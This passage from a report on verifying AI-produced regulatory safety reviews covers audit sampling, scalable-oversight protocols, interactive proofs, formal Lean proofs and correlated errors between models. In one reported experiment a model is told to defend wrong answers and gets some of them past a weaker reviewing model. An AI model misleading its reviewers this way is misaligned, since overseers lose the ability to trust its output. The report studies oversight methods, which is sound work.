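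The 400 claims in the illustrative review all support one decision. An error rate of 1 per cent means four wrong claims, which may all be harmless or may include one that, if corrected, would be a reason to keep the plant shut. A sample of past cases cannot show which is true, because it measures the system's usual performance and this plant may be unusual.

### When a small sample is enough

In November 2026 Texas began its first risk-limiting audit, which uses randomly selected paper ballots to check the outcome of a statewide election. Sixteen states already use the process, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). The audited races include the Senate contest that James Talarico won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points.

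A misread ballot can change the margin between two candidates by at most two votes, so at least 6 per cent of the ballots would have to be wrong for Talarico to have actually lost. If 6 per cent were wrong, a random sample of about 50 ballots would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Real audits use more careful tests that allow for a few innocent errors, but the numbers can be similar. Stark (2023) estimates that one method could confirm a statewide contest in California with about 70 ballots if the reported results are accurate, compared with about 26,700 for a method that compares whole batches. A closer race requires checking more ballots, and a tie requires a full count.

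So few ballots are enough because scattered errors don't change the outcome. A conclusion is ε-robust if it stays the same whenever no more than a fraction ε of its inputs is wrong. If such a conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the inputs must be wrong, and about 3/ε random checks will find at least one of them with 95 per cent probability. Staff therefore only need to check enough inputs to find one error when there are enough errors to change the conclusion.

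Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that it is natural to expect robustness when the inputs are human judgements. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes whenever a few of them err does not mean much. The paper also suggests that redundancy can make a task robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Redundancy helps less when the errors are correlated.

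### The protocol of Guan and colleagues

An election result is a simple count, but an AI system may answer thousands of small questions and combine the answers in a long calculation. A reviewer has to check the calculation as well as the answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that checks both by asking a trusted judge only a few questions. In its example, a language model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers, for each law on a list, whether the company broke it. A human expert could check the answers by reading all the pages, but this would be very expensive.

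The method has four steps:

1. The system records its answer to every small question, such as whether a particular invoice shows a payment to an official. It also records each step by which it combined those answers into its conclusion.
2. The system encodes this record with an error-correcting code, in which any two different records differ in many places. This ties it to a single set of answers.
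3. A program acting for the reviewer reads a few places in the encoded record to check that the recorded answers really lead to the stated conclusion. It restores the system to a saved state before each reading, so that the system cannot adapt its replies to earlier questions.
4. The program draws about 1.8/ε of the small questions at random and puts them to the trusted judge. It accepts the conclusion only if the judge agrees with every recorded answer.

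Suppose the conclusion is false but the calculation passes the third step. Robustness then implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers is wrong. If the program checks t of them, it misses every wrong one with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. This probability is at most one in six because 1.8 is slightly more than the natural logarithm of 6.

The other steps can also fail, so one run has at most a one in three chance of accepting a false conclusion. Five runs reduce that to at most one in 243. If ε is 10 per cent, the judge must give 18 answers per run, whether the system answered a thousand small questions or a million.

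The team tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge a small image classifier that guessed a digit from six of its pixels. In each test, a majority vote of the classifier's guesses on many random six-pixel views of one image decided whether the image showed, say, a 5. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million. Regardless of that number, the program needed a median of about 76 answers from the judge, while the chance of accepting a false result stayed below one in a trillion. In these tests, about 30 per cent of the answers typically had to be wrong to reverse the vote, so by the basic formula, nine random checks would be enough to hold the sampling risk to 5 per cent.

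The program asked fewer questions, but it was faster than asking about every view only when there were more than about seven million views. However, the classifier's answers came from a table prepared in advance and took almost no time, whereas a human expert's answers would take far longer than the rest of the procedure. In the largest tests, the system also did about 60 times as much work as direct evaluation.

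Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was an easy case. They picked 50 images whose majority votes were robust, so the results don't show how often real tasks are robust. They also point out that a reviewer could have estimated a simple majority vote by sampling, without the protocol. The protocol is meant for longer calculations and for questions that depend on earlier answers, but the experiment included neither.

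The company example is untested and may not meet the robustness condition. One payment can be enough to prove bribery, so a wrong answer about one invoice could reverse the finding. The method also requires the whole analysis to be written as a fixed set of logical steps that a computer can check, which an ordinary written report does not provide.

### How one decisive claim breaks the condition

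A majority vote can still be right when a few votes are wrong, but the illustrative plant is safe only if every serious hazard is under control. If a single wrong pressure limit would reverse the conclusion, the review cannot tolerate even one error in 400 claims. The value of ε is then below 1/400, and the number of checks needed exceeds the number of claims. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a reviewer has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right.

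A large data set does not rule this out. In April 2024 the journal Nature published a study projecting that, with high emissions, climate change would make the world economy about 62 per cent smaller in 2100 than it would otherwise be. The US government and the World Bank used its analysis and data for financial planning, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students reran the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. For most countries this changed the result little, but leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss from 62 to 23 per cent.

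The data used in a *Nature* study on economic damages showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90 per cent in 2000. *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where the authors worked, traces the drop to a conversion error. Figures for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong kind of exchange rate, and figures from 2000 onwards came from another source. A reviewer who spot-checked a random tenth of the countries would have had a 90 per cent chance of leaving out Uzbekistan. One of the journal's referees found the results hard to believe but approved the paper after an exchange with the authors.

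Finding the decisive input did not settle the right answer. The researchers corrected the data and also changed their method. Their estimate of the loss by mid-century moved only from 19 to 17 per cent, while the likely range widened from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent. Hsiang objected that they had changed the set-up to get the answer they wanted. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) explains that Nature decided the changes were too large for a correction, and that the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025. Christof Schötz, who had published a separate critique, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored many correlations between regions.

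Leaving out one input at a time can miss a small group of inputs that matter only together. Trying every group is rarely practical. With 400 data points, there are more than a billion ways to leave out four, and at one second each the runs would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) avoid this search in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. For each data point, they estimate how far the result would move if that point counted slightly less. They then add up the largest effects in one direction and rerun the analysis once without those points. If the result changes sign, it depends on the points they removed.

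They applied this to several well-known economics studies. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1 per cent of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results held when 5 or even 10 per cent of the data was removed. The usual measures of statistical uncertainty did not show which results were fragile.

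This kind of test could help a regulator because staff can find out that a result depends on an input without knowing whether the input is correct. Hsiang's team did not need to be experts on Uzbekistan to discover that they should look at its data. A regulator could require the system to submit its calculations in a form that staff can rerun. Staff could then change the inputs one by one and spend most of the 120 hours on those that change the result.

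Removing a data point to see whether the conclusion changes does not show whether it would change if the point stayed in with a wildly wrong value. Staff also cannot rerun an inference written in prose. They can ask what would follow if the inference were false, but they may lack the expertise to answer.

A regulator can also ask for a plant design that depends less on any one claim. For example, a relief valve may be able to protect the main vessel even if the pressure calculation is wrong. The claim that the valve is large enough then needs its own check, preferably one that does not use the same pressure figures.

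### Claims that staff cannot judge

Every formula here assumes that somebody can tell whether a sampled claim is correct. Guan and colleagues' protocol treats the judge's answers as true by definition. Their judge, an image classifier, was right on only 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel views, so the protocol confirmed what the classifier's majority verdict would be, not which digit was in the image. If a human judge consistently misunderstands a type of claim, the protocol will confirm conclusions that contain the same error.

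Auditors use the term "non-sampling risk" for a group of risks that includes overlooking an error in an item they have examined. The PCAOB believes good planning, supervision and professional practice can make this risk negligible. That may be reasonable for accountants examining invoices, but when staff check an AI's inference about reactor chemistry, a supervisor who also cannot do the work will not make the risk negligible.

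Suppose that the regulator's staff can judge sourced facts and calculations but not inferences or judgements of acceptability. A random sample of 40 claims will then include about ten that they cannot assess. If they replace those ten with easier ones, the sample represents only the 300 facts and calculations. If all 20 wrong claims are among the other 100, staff will find none of them, however many facts and calculations they check. Wei argues that AI is least reliable where checking is hardest, which makes this more than a remote possibility.

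The PCAOB has a stricter rule for items that an auditor cannot examine, for example because documents are missing. If the conclusion would change if those items were wrong, the auditor looks for another way to check them. In tests of a company's controls, the auditor ordinarily counts unexamined items as failures.

Under that rule, ten unassessed claims out of 40 would count as an error rate of at least 25 per cent, and the regulator could not approve the review based on the sample. It would have to find someone who can judge the ten claims. On the illustrative figures, an outside specialist would take about 80 hours to do this, compared with 800 hours for all 100 inferences and judgements.

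## Breaking an argument into steps that a reviewer can check

Staff who cannot judge ten claims could hire a specialist for 80 hours, or they could have the system break each claim into smaller ones that they can judge. If the review includes an inference that two failures are unlikely to happen together, staff could ask which components are involved, where each gets its power and who maintains it, and then compare the answers with the plant's drawings. This works only if a false inference always leads to at least one false answer that staff would notice.

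### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have studied an idealised version of this exchange since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof. A prover that can carry out any calculation, however long, tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true, but may be lying. The verifier can do only quick calculations, but can ask randomly chosen questions that the prover cannot prepare for.

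Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to them, and a supplier claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. A supplier who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the supplier has to guess, with less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the inspector has very good evidence of a difference that they still cannot see.

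An interactive proof offers two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability. Soundness is especially useful to a regulator because it holds even against a system that hides its errors where reviewers are least likely to look.

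In the early 1990s, researchers proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. But these problems have exact mathematical definitions, and the prover may need that much time.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Engineers multiply large matrices to calculate, for example, how stress spreads through a vessel. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication without redoing it.

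Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system instead submits a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last number is wrong.

The reviewer tosses two coins to get a random pair t of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1). To multiply a matrix by t, the reviewer multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers in t and adds them up. B times t is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). If C were the correct product, C times t would give the same pair, but it gives (41, 94). The table shows all four possible results of the coin tosses.

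| t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The error is in the second column of C, so the check misses it only when the second coin gives 0. For matrices of any size, a wrong C passes with probability at most one half, because whatever the other coins show, at most one of the two values of the coin for a faulty column can hide the error. Ten checks with fresh coins reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a thousand. The system must submit C before the reviewer tosses the coins, because a system given t = (1, 0) in advance could pass with only the first column correct.

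Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications, while one of these checks takes about three million. If one of the million numbers in C is wrong, a spot-check that recalculates one number at random finds the error one time in a million. Freivalds' check finds it half of the time, because each number in C × t is the sum of about half the numbers in a row of C.

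### When the system and the reviewer both make mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to human reviewers, who sometimes carry out a check wrongly, and to AI systems that sometimes give an inadequate answer to a fair question.

In the main example, an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. In each round the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The claim stays fixed throughout the review, which starts again if the system revises the schedule.

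The method needs three numbers, which the user has to supply and justify:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly. For Freivalds' check it is one half.
- c is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest system answers a question adequately.

Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about botched checks, namely that a false claim always passes them. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

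p = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after each passed check. If any check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. To keep the risk of false acceptance to 5 per cent, the reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 20 (1/0.05). The reviewer also rejects the claim if the rounds run out first.

For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, then p is 0.55 and each pass multiplies the score by about 1.8. Five passes bring it to 19.9, just short of the threshold, so the reviewer needs six.

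The threshold works because a false claim's score cannot grow on average. It rises by a factor of 1/p with probability at most p, and otherwise falls to zero. Since the score starts at 1, it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how the system adapts its answers based on earlier questions.

A true claim is accepted if the system answers adequately and the reviewer checks correctly in all n rounds, so the chance of acceptance is at least (a × c)ⁿ, a bound that falls with every round. The table gives both bounds for checks with q = 0.5, assuming the system always answers adequately.

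| Checks that must pass | False claim accepted, at most (reviewer 90% reliable) | True claim accepted, at least (reviewer 90% reliable) | False claim accepted, at most (reviewer 99% reliable) | True claim accepted, at least (reviewer 99% reliable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 51% | 99% |
| 3 | 17% | 73% | 13% | 97% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 53% | 1.7% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% | 0.1% | 90% |

Each extra round gives the reviewer another chance to catch a false claim, but also to misread a true one. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, a rule strict enough to stop false claims may reject nearly half of the true ones. More rounds also leave less time for each check, which probably makes the reviewer less reliable. A regulator would probably repeat a failed check before refusing a licence, which would save some true claims but let more false ones through. The bounds do not account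 for these repeated checks.

### Five small checks and one large one

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which splitting up the work helps. A reviewer with 120 units of effort has to check the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, using a tool that does exact arithmetic. The aim is to accept an incorrect product at most 5 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 90 per cent of the time.

The reviewer could multiply the matrices in full and compare the results. Done correctly, this would catch any error, but under the model the reviewer has only a 93.8 per cent chance of doing it correctly, so a false product could pass 6.2 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the reviewer could run five Freivalds checks with 24 units of effort each. A false product then passes at most 3.3 per cent of the time, and a true one passes at least 91.1 per cent of the time. Five is the only number of checks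 that meets both targets, because four let through too many false products and six could reject too many true ones.

These results depend on an assumption about how mentally demanding each kind of check is, which nobody has measured. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as the paper assumes, it also meets both targets. The example shows that small checks can be better than one large check, but not how often this is the case.

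Random checks work much less well for the conference schedule. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random draw finds the conflict one time in 100. With a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks, so going through all 100 requirements once would be less work. By the same formula, a single false claim among the 400 in the illustrative review would require about 1,330 passed checks. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because one wrong number affects half of all possible checks, whereas a double-booked speaker affects only one requirement. Dividing a review into small pieces therefore saves little work unless an error in one piece also shows up in many others.

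### Simulations without human reviewers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without human participants. One AI model answered difficult multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, while another, usually weaker, reviewed them and could accept, reject or challenge them. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 advanced science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test from which the team used 513 questions. The table shows how often the reviewing model accepted the first answer unchanged.

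| Answering model and reviewing model | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
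| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right, but on the harder test it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, possibly because it challenged only the parts it partly understood. A human reviewer might do the same, and the transcript could still look like a thorough examination.

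The team also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the reviewer was a smaller model, but the difference may be due to chance. The experiment did not test the mathematical guarantees, because the reviewing models chose their own questions and used no threshold. No one has yet tested whether people can carry out the prescribed checks reliably.

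### Judges who see one step each

Most inferences in a safety review are made in words, and there is no equivalent of Freivalds' randomised check for verbal inferences. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge a verbal argument when each person sees only one step, a method it called factored evaluation.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added opposing quotations. Participants who had not read the review judged either whether the subclaims supported the main claim or whether the quotations supported a subclaim. The team accepted the main claim only if every step seemed sound.

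The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the best rule for combining people's judgements accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. However, the team picked this rule after seeing the results, and two other rules scored 59 and 55 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. People disagreed so much about individual steps that the verdict depended heavily on how the team combined their answers.

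Under one rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight the judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted passages that called them "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but the clues were spread across the review, and the opposing expert could not fit them into a short quotation. The same rule rejected 12 true claims, half of them because the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small argument.

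Ought expected larger arguments and better rebuttals to help, but had not tested them. The experiment was small and exploratory, and its participants were not trained inspectors. But a film review takes minutes to read and needs no technical knowledge, so a safety review would probably be harder to divide this way.

Engineers have long used fault trees to break safety arguments into steps, tracing an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. Suppose the illustrative plant's pressure control fails once in ten years, and its emergency shutdown valve fails to close one time in 100. Multiplying the two gives one burst vessel in 1,000 years. Staff could check both figures against maintenance records and find them correct. But if one in 20 control failures is caused by a power cut that also disables the valve, the vessel will burst about once in 170 years. A judge who saw only one of the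 figures would have no reason to object, because the error lies in assuming that the failures are independent.

Zhang and colleagues describe several later attempts to break up AI output. FActScore (2023) splits a text into single facts and checks each against a reference source. ProgramFC (2023) splits a complex claim into simpler questions for separate programs to handle. These methods make each check smaller, but do not establish how many checks must pass before a reviewer should accept the whole. Studies of ways to help human checkers have had mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to satisfy a weaker verifier also made its solutions easier for people to check in a hurry. Si and colleagues (2024) found that AI explanations made fact-checkers faster, but also led them to accept convincing errors.

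### Claims with no known decomposition

There is no known way to break some of the most important regulatory claims into steps that would reliably expose an error:

- *No serious hazard is missing from the review*, or *these two failures have no common cause.* No set of questions covers hazards or causes that nobody has thought of.
- *The evidence as a whole shows that the drug is safe.* Each study may be weak alone, and the conclusion depends on how they fit together. Ought had a similar problem with film reviews whose overall tone no single sentence conveyed.
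- *The plant will run for 30 years without a major leak.* Much of the evidence does not exist yet.
- *The remaining risk is acceptable.* No check of the facts can settle this.

Staff can still check parts of these claims, and may find an error serious enough to justify rejection. But if every part they check passes, they cannot calculate how likely the whole claim is to be false.

### Proofs that a computer checks in full

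Mathematicians can sometimes break an argument down until no step requires judgement. A formal proof states every step in a precise language, and a program checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. Because the program checks every step, there is no sampling error.

The Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians wanted proofs broken into checkable steps. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right but could not fully certify the calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which the team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the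 formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

AI has since made such proofs much quicker to write. According to Hales, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, is 13 million lines long and took 11 days. The proof uses Lean, the proof-checking software most popular among mathematicians.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. A draft in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument. Maier pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could explain the proof from beginning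 to end.

Even so, other mathematicians certified the proof as correct within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a conventional, human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, 940 pages long. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

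The certification followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out earlier that month in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Computers can do almost all the work on the last three questions. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The last question matters because Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, therefore examined the proof, and all that finished accepted it. One of them checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in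 a run by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Two others have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. This agreement is much better evidence than agreement among Goldman's disciples, because a fault in one program is unlikely to recur in all the others.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has checked it is still basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such results but does not claim to know they are true without having studied them. A regulator can accept relying on authority more easily than a mathematician can, because it needs to know whether a claim is true and can often manage without understanding why. But understanding why would help it judge whether the result still applies when the plant changes.

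### What people still have to read

A person still has to answer Buzzard's question about what the statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

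A more dangerous mistake is to write a formal statement that is true but weaker than the one the reader has in mind. Lean will accept a correct proof of it, and a reader who checks only whether Lean accepted the proof will think the stronger statement has been proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a lesser result from the same paper.

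Even the statement of a theorem can be long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. To understand what it proves, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the key ones carefully.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was more reliable. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, and experts had examined it, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. A regulator could get the same protection by writing its own statement before it commissions the work, or by paying an independent specialist to write one.

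### Why few regulatory questions fit

Formal proof suits questions about rules and software. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon Web Services verifies Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what in a computer system. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that it has certain security properties. Because the proof covers only the model, they then run the model and the real software on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match.

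A chemical plant differs from its model in more ways than a program does. In the illustrative review, a formal proof might show that the solution to a set of equations stays below 12 bar for every temperature in a given range, but not that the equations describe this vessel, that the steel is as thick as the drawings indicate, or that the range includes start-up temperatures. The Department of Energy's licensing tool Gordian had trouble distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges. If a formal statement contained the same confusion, Lean could accept a valid proof that the plant is safe in normal operation, which is not what the regulator needs to know.

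Of the 400 claims, the 100 calculations are the most natural candidates for formal proof. But each calculation takes three hours to check, and staff would still have to spend most of that time checking the inputs and the choice of model.

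## Doing the work again by an independent route

Staff can also test the claimed peak pressure by having somebody else calculate it from the plant's documents, without seeing the review's figure. If both calculations give 7 bar, staff have some evidence that the figure is right, without having to follow either calculation. That evidence is weaker if both calculations could have gone wrong in the same way.

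### Five ways to get a second result

| Second route | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same system, run again | Slips that vary from run to run | Anything the system consistently gets wrong |
| A different AI model | Also mistakes peculiar to the first model | Misconceptions that both models have |
| Conventional software, written separately | Arithmetic errors, invented figures, skipped steps | Wrong inputs, and wrong equations if both use the same ones |
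| An outside expert team | Also wrong assumptions and missing hazards | Beliefs that the whole field shares, and AI errors if the team uses the same model |
| A simplified calculation that bounds the answer | Results outside the possible range | Any error that stays within the range |

Running the same system again is the easiest way to repeat the work, but it reveals the least. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected by asking OpenAI models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, the science test used in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those cases the answer was wrong. Although the students wrote their own prompts, on 28 per cent of the questions the model consistently gave a wrong answer to every student who tried.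 Current models get most of these questions right, but repetition still cannot expose an error that a system makes every time. It is more useful when the answers vary between runs, because this shows the reviewer that the system may be guessing.

An outside team can find the most kinds of error, but on the illustrative figures, producing all 400 claims again would take 2,940 hours, compared with 1,200 hours to check them. A regulator could use this method only for a few decisive claims.

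Staff who could never do the full calculation may still be able to calculate a bound. Suppose the illustrative vessel is sealed and holds gas at 3 bar and 20 °C, and nothing in the plant can heat it above 600 °C. The gas pressure rises in proportion to absolute temperature, here from 293 to 873 kelvin, so it cannot exceed about 9 bar. If the vessel's limit is 12 bar, it is safe from overpressure whether or not the review's figure of 7 bar is exact. The bound fails if a reaction produces more gas, so somebody must know enough chemistry to rule that out. A bound of 15 bar would not show whether the vessel is safe, since the true peak might still be 7 bar, and refusing the plant because of it could be a false rejection.

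### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose two systems each get a fraction p of the claims wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a fraction p². If their errors have a correlation r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail on the same claims, both are wrong on a fraction

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. When r is 1, the two terms add up to p, so the second system catches none of the first one's errors. The table applies the formula to the illustrative review, assuming each system errs on 5 per cent of the 400 claims, and its figures are rounded.

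| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems wrong | 1 claim | 12 claims |
| Only one system wrong | 38 claims | 15 claims |
| Both systems right | 361 claims | 372 claims |
| Chance that a claim is wrong if both systems give the same answer | 1 in 362 | 1 in 31 |

The last row assumes that two wrong answers always match. A claim from one system alone has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, so agreement between the correlated systems adds little evidence that the claim is right.

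The correlated pair produces fewer disputes, which could wrongly reassure a reviewer. If staff could settle every dispute in three hours, settling the 38 disputes from the pair with independent errors would take 114 of their 120 hours and leave one error in the review. Settling those from the correlated pair would take about 45 hours and leave 12 errors.

When two systems are both wrong, a reviewer can still detect a problem by comparing their answers, unless the answers match. If a vessel's true peak pressure is 10 bar and the systems give 7 and 13, the reviewer can see that at least one is wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but a calculation can produce many different wrong figures. A regulator can therefore learn more by asking both systems for a figure, such as the peak pressure, than by asking whether the pressure stays below the limit. Even then, two systems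 that start from the same wrong temperature may arrive at the same wrong pressure.

### Measurements of correlated errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

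The overlap was larger still in a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. All the models had to answer from memory, so systems that can look up the law might behave differently.

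In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report a correlation close to the 0.6 in the example. They asked models to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs for which they knew the right choice. For each group of n models with an average correlation of r, they estimated how many fully independent models would provide as much information, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

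| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent models | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from three different companies, but together they provide little more information than one. The group of all eleven has the most independent information, but its majority vote is less accurate than that of the best three because the weaker models cast many wrong votes. The correlation also does not seem to be limited to ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared them with another type of AI judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated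 nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those 17. That was about 5 per cent of the problems, whereas a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent.

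These studies show that a regulator should not assume two models are independent just because they have different names. Most of the studies used questions with short answers and an answer key, so they do not measure how often two systems would make the same mistake in a long safety review.

### Whether the second model must be stronger

A public body may not have access to a model as capable as the one that wrote the review. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (March 2026), Gorbett and Jana tested whether a model of similar size from another family could check the first model's answers. They ran each answer through the second model and measured how improbable each word was according to that model. They then tested whether these "surprise" scores were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On their scale, 0.5 means the score is no better than a coin toss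 at telling wrong answers from right ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

The result depended on the task:

- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, a stronger checker had no clear advantage. The highest scores came from pairs of similar size, such as 0.90 when Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B.
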